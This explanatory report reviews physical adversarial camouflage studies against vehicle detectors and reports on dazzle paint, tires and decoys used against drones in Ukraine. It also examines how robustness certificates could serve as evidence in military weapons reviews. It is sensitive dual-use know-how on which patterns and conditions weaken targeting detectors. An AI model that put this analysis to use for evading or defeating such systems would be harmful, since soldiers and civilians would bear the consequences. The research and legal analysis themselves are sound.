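A patch on a roof is invisible from the road, so other researchers cover the whole car. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered a 1:18 scale model car with a pattern designed on four detectors. They counted an attack as successful when a detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%. The success rate was 65.7% on those four detectors, and 72.8% and 70.6% on two other groups of detectors. All three rates were about ten percentage points lower than in the simulator.

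The pattern therefore worked at least as well on detectors that were not used to design it. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many photographs these rates are based on, or the corresponding rate for the unpainted model. In their simulator, most earlier patterns were much weaker from the side, where windows and wheels fill more of the view.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) photographed a full-size Audi with six cameras arranged as on a self-driving car, collecting 150 samples for each of three paint schemes. They tested four detectors that combine the six views into a map of the surroundings. With the new pattern, the detectors lost between 42% and 64% of the detections they had made with normal paint. With an older pattern, designed for single-camera detectors, they lost 29% to 43%.

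Some of these losses may be misplaced boxes. A detection counted only if the predicted box and the true box shared at least half of the area or volume they covered together. For a car 1.9 meters wide, a correctly sized box fails this test if it is 0.65 meters too far to one side. That error matters to a self-driving car, but it would hardly hide the vehicle from a weapon's operator. All the views were also from the ground, so the test provides little evidence about drones.

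In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to fool people as well as detectors. Their method, developed with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, recolors a vehicle to resemble its surroundings, or something common in such scenes, while lowering the detector's confidence. For the physical test, they projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone. They report a clear drop in confidence but give no success rate in the main text. Projected light also differs from paint because the surface underneath keeps its own color.

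### A wrapped Peugeot

The main evidence for doubt comes from Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a March preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They wrapped a Peugeot 307 in printed film and took 394 photographs of the car with and without it, including full circles at two distances and shots from a roof about two stories up. They also compared the results with those for a simulated car and a scale model. The table shows the share of cars that three of the detectors missed, without and then with the pattern.

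| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

For YOLOv5, the pattern raised the miss rate by 30.7 percentage points in simulation and 13.1 on the real car. For RT-DETR, it raised the rate by 50.2 points in simulation but only 2.5 on the real car. Two older designs, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the unwrapped one. Di and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in light and camera positions during the week between the two sets of photographs. Shifts of a few points may therefore not be due to the pattern.

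Results on the scale model did not reliably predict results on the real car. The pattern raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 30 percentage points on the scale model, far more than on the Peugeot. YOLOv5's miss rate on the scale model fell, but its share of correct boxes also dropped, from 97% to 45%. The detectors missed about a third or more of the unpainted scale models, compared with less than 5% of the photographs of the unpainted car.

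This experiment probably understates what a careful attacker could do. Di and colleagues took a pattern designed for a different car and for YOLOv3, stretched it to fit the Peugeot and enlarged it from a version made for a scale model. Each step could have made the pattern less effective, so the test measures the combined loss from changing the car, the detector and the setting, not the loss from moving to the real world alone. Lyu and colleagues used an Audi in both simulation and physical tests, which may be one reason for their higher rates.

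Light also matters. In 200 further photographs taken between late afternoon and dusk, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time. Di and colleagues suggest that the camera recorded less of the pattern's detail, so the detectors relied more on the car's outline.

The paper's evidence from overhead views is weaker. In 26 drone photographs, detectors gave the wrapped car labels such as "snowboard", "bottle" and "cell phone", and the paper concludes that overhead views are especially vulnerable. But it reports no overhead results for the unwrapped car, which the detectors might also have mislabeled because they were trained on everyday photographs, not aerial ones.

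### Why the success rates are not comparable

The table shows how differently these studies measured success.

| Study | Target | Detectors | Views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three full-size cars, patch or strips | YOLOv3 | 5,783 video frames with patches | Score falls to 20–75% of its usual level |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model car, whole surface | Three groups | No count given with the rates | 66–73% of samples below 50% confidence |
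| Lyu and colleagues | Full-size Audi, whole surface | Four for self-driving | 150 six-camera samples per paint scheme | 42–64% of previously detected cars lost |
| Di and colleagues | Full-size Peugeot, whole surface | Six general | 394 photographs, wrapped and unwrapped | Miss rate changes by −3 to +13 points |

The choice of detection threshold alone can determine whether an attack counts as a success. Suppose a pattern lowers a car's detection score from 0.90 to 0.30. The attack succeeds under the threshold of 0.50 that Liu and colleagues used, but fails under the threshold of 0.25 that Di and colleagues used, because the detector still finds the car.

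Studies also differ in how they count cars that the detector misses even without a pattern. In the simulation by Di and colleagues, YOLOv5 missed 28.8% of unpainted cars and 59.5% of painted ones. A researcher could report this as a success rate of 59.5%, a rise of 30.7 percentage points in misses, or a loss of at least 43% of the cars detected without paint. The last measure, which is closest to the one Lyu and colleagues used, gives about 14% for the real Peugeot.

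The effect also depends on the detector. The Peugeot's pattern raised the miss rate by 13.1 points for YOLOv5, 5.8 for YOLOv8 and 3.0 for YOLO11. Newer detectors may be more robust, or they may have less in common with YOLOv3, the network the pattern was designed for. Either way, the 2021 results for YOLOv3 don't show how the same patches would affect a current system.

A 1:18 scale model one meter from the camera looks as large as a real car at 18 meters, but there is much less air between it and the camera to blur or fade the pattern.

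A high miss rate in single photographs may also mean little for a drone that films continuously. If a detector missed a vehicle in 64% of frames and the frames were independent, it would miss the vehicle in ten consecutive frames only about 1% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because the pattern, light and angle change slowly. In the worst case, the detector fails in the same long stretch of video every time. This dependence also makes the large frame count in the study by Du and colleagues less informative, since their 4,699 street frames with patches amount to about three minutes of film.

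### Which attacks a certificate could cover

None of these patterns would fit in a useful norm ball. Suppose a car fills a fifth of a 224 by 224 color photograph and new paint changes each of its pixel values by 0.3. The L∞ distance is about 77 steps, compared with the usual radius of 8, and the L2 distance is 52, compared with 1.16 in the earlier smoothing example.

A single roof patch is the best candidate for a patch certificate. Woo and Lee give its size as about one square meter, which is less than 0.03% of an aerial frame showing 60 by 60 meters of ground. In a tight crop around a car of 4.5 by 1.8 meters, the patch covers about 12%, well above the 2% that many studies certify. The certificate would also have to apply to detectors, as DetectorGuard's does, and it would not cover a frame in which several cars carry patches.

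The strips are harder to cover, although they take up little area. Three of them, each 3.2 meters long, surround the car on three sides. A square mask large enough to cover all three would also hide most of the car. A developer could instead treat them as three separate patches, but with 36 masks, PatchCleanser would then need to check about 2.4 million masked copies of each image.

The umbrella in *FlyTrap* is one compact region, but it fills more of the picture as the drone approaches and may outgrow the certified size. Certificates for detectors also require only some overlap, so a box that shrinks around part of the person would still satisfy them while the drone flew closer.

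No certificate described so far covers the wrapped Peugeot, the covered Audi or the painted model car, because their patterns extend beyond a small region and are neither movements nor changes in the weather. An image generator like the one Fang and colleagues used could, in principle, define a perturbation set of repainted vehicles, as other generators do for fog. This is only a suggestion, and the generator would probably be far too large for current verifiers. An attacker could also choose a pattern that the generator cannot produce.

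The attacks that certificates cover best may be the weaker ones. On aerial images, Fang and colleagues compared small pixel changes and patches with their own method, which recolors the whole vehicle. The average precision of two detectors was about 98% without an attack, 83% to 98% with small pixel changes, 89% to 97% with patches, and 12% to 23% with recoloring. The test was digital, and the method could tailor the colors to each photograph, which real paint can't do.

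Lyu and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulator. A published patch lowered one detector's score from 0.618 to 0.601, while their whole-car pattern lowered it to 0.191. However, they did not adapt the patch to their setup, and the roof patches in the 2021 street test show that a patch designed for its target can have a larger effect.

### Certified defenses and physical attacks

None of the physical experiments described here included a certified defense. The figures given earlier for PatchCleanser, HiCert and MRCert come from tests on image datasets such as ImageNet, with no printed patches.

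Lyu and colleagues tried a defense without a certificate, retraining detectors on 500 simulated samples showing a car with their pattern. One detector's score on the patterned car rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its level for a normally painted car. Another's rose from 0.285 to 0.479, still well below its 0.721 for a normally painted car. Training and testing used the same pattern in a simulator, so the result doesn't show how the detectors would handle a new pattern or a real car.

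A physical test of a patch certificate would need careful planning, because photographing a car before and after attaching a patch also introduces small differences in light and position throughout the picture, which the certificate does not cover. Woo and Lee note that closely matched pairs of photographs are difficult to obtain from the air. If a certified network labeled the first photograph correctly and the second one wrongly, the proof could still be valid, because the second photograph was outside the certified set.

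MRCert's check on arriving images avoids this problem because it needs only the photograph with the patch. A developer could crop the vehicles from footage like that of Du and colleagues, run the check on each crop, and count the correct certified labels, the wrong certified labels and the crops without a certificate. A wrong certified label would need investigation, because the network might have mislabeled the car without the patch too, or the patch might have been larger than the certified size or cast a shadow beyond its edge.

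## Dazzle paint and decoys in the war in Ukraine

Russian forces fighting Ukraine have laid tires on bombers, painted trucks in bold stripes and placed mannequins beside roads. Outside experts think at least part of the purpose is to mislead computer vision. Press reports contain expert opinion and claims from both sides but no detection rates, so it is unclear how well any of these measures works. The difference between a disguise and a decoy matters for a certificate because painting stripes on a truck leaves its correct label unchanged, whereas a mannequin behind a mock gun should not be labeled a gun crew.

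### Tires on bombers

Satellite photographs from August 2023 show Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tires on their wings and fuselages. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favors the explanation that the tires confuse weapons that compare a camera image with stored pictures of targets, though some observers thought the tires might physically protect the aircraft. Ukraine had by then received Storm Shadow missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets at the end of their flight.

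The best-known statement about the effect comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. At a public discussion in September 2024, she said that with tires on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore named no model and gave no failure rate. She was arguing that users need to be able to retrain models quickly, because if an update takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and the model fails again.

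Ukraine's drone attack on several air bases in June 2025 is weak evidence about whether the tires work. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) identifies tires on the wings of aircraft that the drones reached. The tires would matter only if the drones used image matching, and The War Zone's *Russian Strategic Bombers Destroyed In Unprecedented Wide Scale Drone Attack* notes that human pilots or satellite coordinates could have guided them instead. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine used museum aircraft to train software to hit weak spots. Even if it did, the footage doesn't show how often the software failed, because Ukraine's security service chose which clips to release.

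A patch certificate could cover one tire, or a stack in one place, but not tires spread along both wings.

### Striped trucks

Pictures of Russian trucks painted in black and white began to circulate in late May 2026. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns extend over the wheels. Ukraine was then stepping up attacks on supply roads as far as 200 kilometers behind the front, and one of its weapons was the Hornet, a US-made drone reported to cost $6,000. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the drone's operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack.

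Two specialists told RFE/RL that the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that patterns missing from a drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint puts trucks outside the detector's training distribution. Neither cited a test on striped trucks. There is also no indication in the reports that anyone used a detector to design the stripes, whereas researchers did use one to design the printed patterns in the physical tests.

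Retraining could remove the advantage, but Humphreys thinks it would take thousands of images of painted trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern and force another round of retraining. Each retrained network would also need new certificates.

Thermal cameras may weaken the effect too. In *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, Khomenko reports that, according to the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, paint makes no difference to thermal cameras. Experts cited in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 report, are more cautious. Branka Marijan, of the research group Project Ploughshares, expects very little protection if the drone relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) says the result also depends on how the drone combines input from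 its cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. Sunlight heats black paint more than white, so the stripes might show up in a thermal image on a bright day.

A person can easily recognize a truck despite its stripes, which make it more conspicuous. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology program, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes a strike. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) states that human operators still fly the drones remotely. But authorization corrects only false detections. An operator can reject a civilian truck that the software has flagged, but can't approve an attack on a striped truck that the software missed unless someone is also watching the video. Missed detections matter more when people watch less closely, for example when one operator supervises several drones.

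People on both sides doubt that the paint works. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), a Ukrainian drone commander says it will not prevent strikes, though he would have reason to say so even if it did. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 also expects it to have no effect on modern software, but adds that only combat will show whether he is right. His doubt is stronger evidence because it goes against his own side's hopes, but neither man offers data.

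Videos of burning striped trucks can't show whether the stripes make trucks harder to detect, because they leave out the trucks that drones never noticed. A useful test would run the same detector on footage of plain and striped trucks under similar conditions and count the misses. It would need about 200 independent sightings of each kind of truck to have an 80% chance of recognizing a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%. Ukraine's forces may have enough footage, but they have little reason to publish the result.

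### Mannequins and painted aircraft

In November 2026 several outlets reported dummy air-defense positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes mannequins in military gear posed as the small teams that shoot down drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) also reports pickup trucks with mock machine guns, and UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the vehicles no longer run.

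Much of this comes from one Telegram channel, Exilenova+, which posted a 12-second video, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026). The channel suggested that the dummies were probably meant for drones that find and attack targets on their own. That is a guess about Russian intentions, and it fits poorly with Brave1's statement that a human authorizes every strike. The dummies might also be meant to fool that human. UNN states that there is no reliable data on their effect.

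Decoys had apparently drawn fire in this war by 2024. According to Berliner Zeitung, Ukraine's air force commander said that year that Russian missiles had hit mock Patriot launchers and aircraft. This doesn't show whether software or a person chose those targets. In War on the Rocks, the founder of a decoy company writes that decoys' effect on automated classifiers is a hypothesis, because outsiders can't observe the classifiers' decisions. Although he would gain from a stronger claim, he also expects any advantage to be brief, because a system that has seen confirmed fakes can learn to label them.

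Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the concrete at its air bases. Justin Bronk, quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, thinks they are probably meant to attract drones that use simple image recognition. Such paintings expose a weakness in certificates for camera movement, which usually assume a flat scene and so are exact for a painted bomber but only approximate for a real one. A developer could therefore more easily certify that a drone keeps its label for the painting than for the aircraft parked next to it.

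### Why a stability proof cannot deal with a decoy

Because paint leaves the correct label unchanged, a certificate could in principle cover it. As explained earlier, no certificate can allow arbitrary colors over the whole vehicle, so a developer would have to restrict the patterns, for example by dividing the visible side of a truck into 40 panels, five high and eight wide, and letting each be any shade from black to white. The image then depends on 40 numbers instead of 150,528, and each pixel depends on them linearly. If a verifier proved that the classifier outputs "truck" for every combination of shades, the proof would cover about a trillion black-and-white patterns and all the patterns with gray panels.

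The set would not include the swirls or any stripes that cut across a panel. It would include a dark cross on a white background, which takes only five dark panels, and a red cross can look the same to a camera without color. A network certified on this set would then have to classify an ambulance of the same model as a truck, which is the same conflict as in the emblem example. This construction is only a sketch, but any set of paint patterns needs a similar check for patterns that change the vehicle's correct label.

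A certificate can guarantee the wrong answer for a decoy. Suppose a camera photographs a distant truck that covers 30 by 12 pixels, and the network is certified to answer "truck" for every image within an L2 distance of 1.16 of that photo. A mock-up then replaces the truck, and the camera takes the same picture again. If the two pictures differ only on the vehicle, by 0.03 in each color value, their distance is 0.03 × √1,080, or 0.99. The mock-up picture is therefore inside the ball, and the network is guaranteed to classify it as a truck. At half the range, the vehicle covers four times as many pixels, so the distance doubles to 1.97 and the mock-up picture falls outside a ball of the same radius. It would be inside an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 at both ranges, because 0.03 is 7.65/255.

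If the developer obtains pictures of the mock-up and trains the network to label it "decoy", the old certificate can no longer hold. The network's certified accuracy at a radius of 1.16 may fall even though the network has improved.

Most mock-ups will not stand exactly where a photographed truck once stood, so their images will lie far outside the ball. The certificate does not constrain the network's output there, and the network may still classify the mock-ups as trucks because it has learned to recognize trucks in new places. Decoys exploit this ability, which also makes the network useful. A perfect mock-up would produce the same image as a real truck, so no classifier could tell them apart without other evidence, such as engine heat or signs of movement. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, similarly said in remarks quoted by The War Zone that an inflatable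 F-35 is not enough against advanced algorithms, and that a decoy also has to imitate an aircraft's signature and pattern of life.

### Military buses and school buses

A developer might respond to new paint by training the network to ignore color and pattern, but the network could then mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. If a system learns to find military buses, De Cubber told RFE/RL, "you wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses".

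Suppose the army and a school use the same model of bus, one painted green and the other yellow. If a certificate guarantees that the network will label the army's bus "military bus" under any repainting, the network must also give that label to the school's bus. The developer can exclude yellow from the certified colors, but the network may then miss a military bus that someone has painted yellow. Better proofs can't remove this conflict, because only color distinguishes the two buses in the picture.

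Retraining on the new patterns carries a milder form of the same risk. The War Zone suggests that drones could be trained to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building. This concern is more serious on the supply roads, which RFE/RL says civilian and military vehicles share.

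Even a small false alarm rate can do a lot of harm on such a road. For example, suppose 100 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles pass, and retraining raises the detection rate from 60% to 85% but the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 2%. The system would then find 25 more trucks but flag 20 civilian vehicles instead of five. A developer who reported only the robustness of the label "truck" would miss the extra false alarms.

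### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A system can decline to classify images unlike its training data instead of extending a label to cover new appearances. The simplest version rejects an image if the system's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the leading class, is below a threshold. A person can then look at the image, or the weapon can hold fire. This could protect a school bus if the training data contained nothing like it, but it would also help the crew of a striped truck. A good mock-up would not be rejected, because it resembles the real targets in the training images.

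Without special training, a network's confidence is a poor guide because it can be very high even for images unrelated to the network's task. Developers can train a network to give low confidence on a large collection of unrelated images, but an attacker may still be able to raise it with small pixel changes. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defenses against such attacks and built ProoD, a system whose rejections come with a proof.

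ProoD combines an ordinary classifier with a second, smaller network that estimates the probability p that an image is familiar. If p is low, the system spreads its answer evenly over the K classes, whatever the classifier reports. The final confidence can never exceed

1/K + (1 − 1/K)·p.

Interval bounds give the largest value that p can reach within an L∞ ball around an unfamiliar image. With ten classes and a largest p of 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 throughout the ball. A system that rejects images with confidence below 0.5 would therefore reject every image in the ball. If p could reach 0.6, the limit would be 0.64, which is above the threshold, so the bound would not prove that every image is rejected.

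Because only the small network needs bounds, the classifier can have any design. This avoids a weakness of an earlier method, GOOD, which computes bounds for the whole classifier. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), which introduced GOOD, claims almost no loss of accuracy on familiar images. Meinke and colleagues disagree. They say GOOD's 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below that of the best networks, and that the method does not scale to ImageNet.

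ProoD guarantees that an unfamiliar image stays rejected after a small change. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out changes to familiar images, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who makes a real truck look unfamiliar, as the striped paint may do. Each proof also starts from a particular unfamiliar image on which p is already low. For a kind of civilian vehicle that the developer never tried, the only evidence comes from tests on other unfamiliar images.

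*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) offers a different guarantee, which applies to images far from the training data. The model's confidence provably falls as an image gets farther from everything in training. But pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data, and a photograph of a school bus may be quite close to one of a military bus. Meinke and colleagues say their approach gives no guarantee for such nearby images when the recognition task is complex.

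Randomized smoothing can certify rejection as well. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) removes the added noise with an image-generating model, which allows certificates to be computed for standard rejection methods. However, *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024), which applies smoothing to the search for defects in manufactured goods, reports that too much noise covers the defect. On a road, noise strong enough to certify a large radius could likewise hide an unusual feature, such as the lettering on a school bus.

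## Using a certificate as evidence in a weapons review

Many armies review a weapon before fielding it, and a developer could offer the reviewers a robustness certificate as evidence that the target-recognition network is dependable. But the certificate is a proof about stored images, and the reviewers have to judge how the weapon will behave in use. The developer therefore needs further premises to connect the two, and evidence for each premise.

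### What reviewers must establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The article prescribes no tests. One rule that reviewers apply bans weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A weapon could break this rule if its network often mistakes ambulances for army trucks. Missing half the enemy's trucks would make the weapon less effective but would not in itself make it unlawful, so the legal review depends mostly on how often the network mistakes other things for targets.

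The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policies. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires legal reviews that address the law of war. It also requires testing, training and doctrine to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023) points out that an earlier version used "ensure" instead, and calls the new wording softer. The directive's section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, so the wording was not softened throughout.

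Two other clauses affect certificates. One requires AI that is "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing", so resistance to attacks alone is not enough. The other requires testers to verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If the requirements specified a certified accuracy and a perturbation set, a certificate could satisfy this clause even if the set included no perturbation an enemy would use.

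These demands also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, but such weapons don't need the extra approval by senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous ones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, and U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of waivers.

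The directive's text may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest known. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would offset any cut in testing.

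Reviewers of counter-drone weapons already have less time. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reposted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, sets a general limit of ten days for legal reviews of these weapons, starting once reviewers have the necessary information. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), apparently the same memo. Reviewers could rerun many proofs in ten days, but they could not photograph vehicles in another season, so they would have to rely on the evidence in the developer's file.

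The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, takes a stricter position on predictability. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the weapons that remain, it recommended limits such as restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that condition, but a truck model that civilians also drive does not. The position doesn't bind states. It concerns whether people can predict what a weapon will strike, where and when, so a drone with a perfectly stable network may still be unpredictable if its user doesn't know which vehicles will come down the road.

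### From a proof to a prediction

A developer might offer reviewers this argument:

1. The network gives the same label to every image in the stated set around each tested image.
2. That label is right.
3. The changes met in the field fall within the set.
4. The tested images resemble those that the weapon will meet.

Therefore the weapon recognizes targets predictably.

A proof can establish only the first premise, and usually only for some of the tested images. If the developer used randomized smoothing and certified an L2 ball for 60% of the images, the premise holds for those images, apart from a small chance of sampling error. It also holds only if the drone in flight classifies each image by the same vote over noisy copies. Reviewers would need the exact weights, the noise level, the number of copies and the result for each image, and someone other than the developer should repeat the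 calculation. If the developer used bound propagation, it would be useful to check the proofs with a second program, since false proofs have been found in the yearly contest.

The second premise requires the label to be right for every changed image as well as the original. A patch certificate of the PatchCleanser kind doesn't establish this, because certified accuracy is measured against the labels of the original images. The certificate allows any content in a 32-pixel square, including a red cross, so a certificate for an army truck can also cover a picture of an ambulance, as in the earlier emblem example. A developer can support this premise with records of what each photographed vehicle was, and with pairs of photographs showing the same model with and without protective markings. Labels added later to pictures from a war are weaker evidence.

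An example for the third premise is a semantic certificate that covers uniform haze letting through at least 80% of the light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which haze reduces contrast to about 2%. By that definition, the certificate applies only if visibility is at least 17.5 times the distance to the target, which is about seven kilometers for a target at 400 meters and about 17.5 kilometers for one at one kilometer. A reviewer can use weather records to find how often an area meets that condition. The developer also needs photographs in real haze, because a proof about haze produced by a formula or generator covers only that simulated haze.

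A developer can't use weather records to predict what an enemy will do. If visibility is below seven kilometers on a tenth of days, the third premise fails about that often, but it may fail at every encounter if a crew can make smoke whenever it hears a drone. Against an adversary who adapts, the developer has to show that the set contains every feasible countermeasure of the relevant kind, which is much harder than showing that it contains the common ones.

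The fourth premise extends the result from the test photographs to vehicles that nobody has photographed yet. A geometric certificate may cover each truck in the test photographs turned by up to ten degrees, but the weapon will encounter other trucks on other roads, so this step is statistical. If the developer draws 1,000 photographs at random from the kind the weapon will take and certifies 62% of them, the certified share for new photographs of that kind is probably within three percentage points of 62%. If the 1,000 photographs show only 20 trucks, 50 times each, and results for the same truck have a correlation of 0.3, the sample is only as informative as about 64 independent photographs, and the margin grows to 12 points.

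Accuracy fell sharply on new scenes in Shaya's radar tests, which suggests that neither margin is meaningful if the photographs come from places unlike those of intended use. The best support for the fourth premise would be separate results for each site, based on photographs that the developer kept out of training and that come from the places and seasons of intended use.

That evidence also becomes outdated as the enemy repaints vehicles. The Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to verify, before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and data. Such monitoring doesn't seem to be routine. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, three didn't know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, according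 to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included target recognition and counter-camouflage, according to a photo caption to the same story, by Eisner (2026). Some were still at an early stage, which may partly explain the officials' uncertainty.

Weaknesses in separate premises also compound. If the first two premises hold for 60% of images and field changes stay within the set in 80% of encounters, the guarantee covers between 40% and 60% of encounters. Multiplying the figures gives 48%, which is correct only if the two conditions are independent. If the distant vehicles that are hardest to certify are also the ones behind the thickest haze, coverage will be closer to 60%. An enemy who uses smoke or paint where the network would otherwise succeed will push it toward 40%. The network may still be right in encounters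 the guarantee doesn't cover, but only tests can show how often.

### What certificates offer a reviewer

Certificates address the directive's concern with adaptive adversaries in a way that tests can't. An enemy who reads a test report can invent an attack that the testers didn't try, but no attack inside the certified set can change the label of a certified image.

Trying to certify a network can also reveal that it is fragile, like the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 contest, before anyone builds a drone around it. A developer who finds the weakness in a few hours of computing can retrain the network before paying for flight tests.

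A reviewer can also use certificates to rank two companies' networks by the number of images with proved labels, provided both were certified on the same images with the same perturbation set and time limit. The ranking applies only to that perturbation set and, as the haze tests on traffic signs showed, may be reversed for another.

The Department of Defense directive also requires testing to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. Each update needs new proofs, but a computer can run them without a new trial. At the speed reported for MRCert, certifying 2,000 images would take less than an hour and a half. Rerunning the proofs fits the directive's preference for automated tools when testers check that changes have not degraded safety features. The new proofs would show whether retraining for striped trucks had made the network more fragile on the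 old test images, but they would not show whether it now recognized striped trucks.

### How a bare percentage misleads

Certified percentages can measure different things. HiCert's 82% was for raising an alarm, while PatchCleanser's 62% was for returning the right label. A reviewer who saw only the two percentages would probably prefer HiCert and overlook its many false alarms. Those alarms matter because the directive explicitly states that minimizing failures does not mean never engaging targets.

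As with DeepG's results for rotation, the certified percentage also depends on whether the developer counts all images or only those the network labeled correctly. Both figures are accurate, but a seller has an obvious reason to report the second, which is larger.

An average can also hide poor results on the class that matters most to a lawyer. Suppose a test set contains 900 tanks and 100 ambulances, and the developer certifies 95% of the tanks but only 20% of the ambulances. The overall figure is 87.5%. A reviewer could easily mistake this for the chance of a correct answer in the field, or the remaining 12.5% for the failure rate. For false targets, a more useful figure would be the share of ambulance photographs for which no image in the surrounding norm ball receives a target label.

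Catching these problems takes specialists, and the Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI has few. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO found the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway were still incomplete. The directive takes its definition of "robust AI" from that document.

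### A statement that a certificate justifies

A developer can avoid most of these misunderstandings by writing out what the proof covers. The following statement uses an invented network and invented results:

> We tested classifier TR-7, weights version 7.3, using PatchCleanser with 36 masks. The test set was 2,000 cropped drone photographs, 1,600 of army trucks and 400 of military ambulances, taken at one test range in clear daylight in May 2026. For 1,040 trucks (65%) and 140 ambulances (35%), we proved that the procedure returns the correct label whatever appears inside any one upright square of up to 32 by 32 pixels in the 224 by 224 crop, if every other pixel stays the same. We have no proof for the other 820 photographs. The proofs do not cover larger or multiple patches, netting, paint outside the square, decoys, haze, new viewpoints, other places or sensors, later versions of the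 weights, or errors by the detector that makes the crops.

Reviewers will also want the size in meters. If a truck eight meters long fills the width of the crop, 32 pixels correspond to about 1.1 meters. The certificate would cover a one-meter square panel on the truck's side, provided the panel appeared upright in the picture and its shadow stayed inside the 32-pixel square. A panel two meters wide would be too large.

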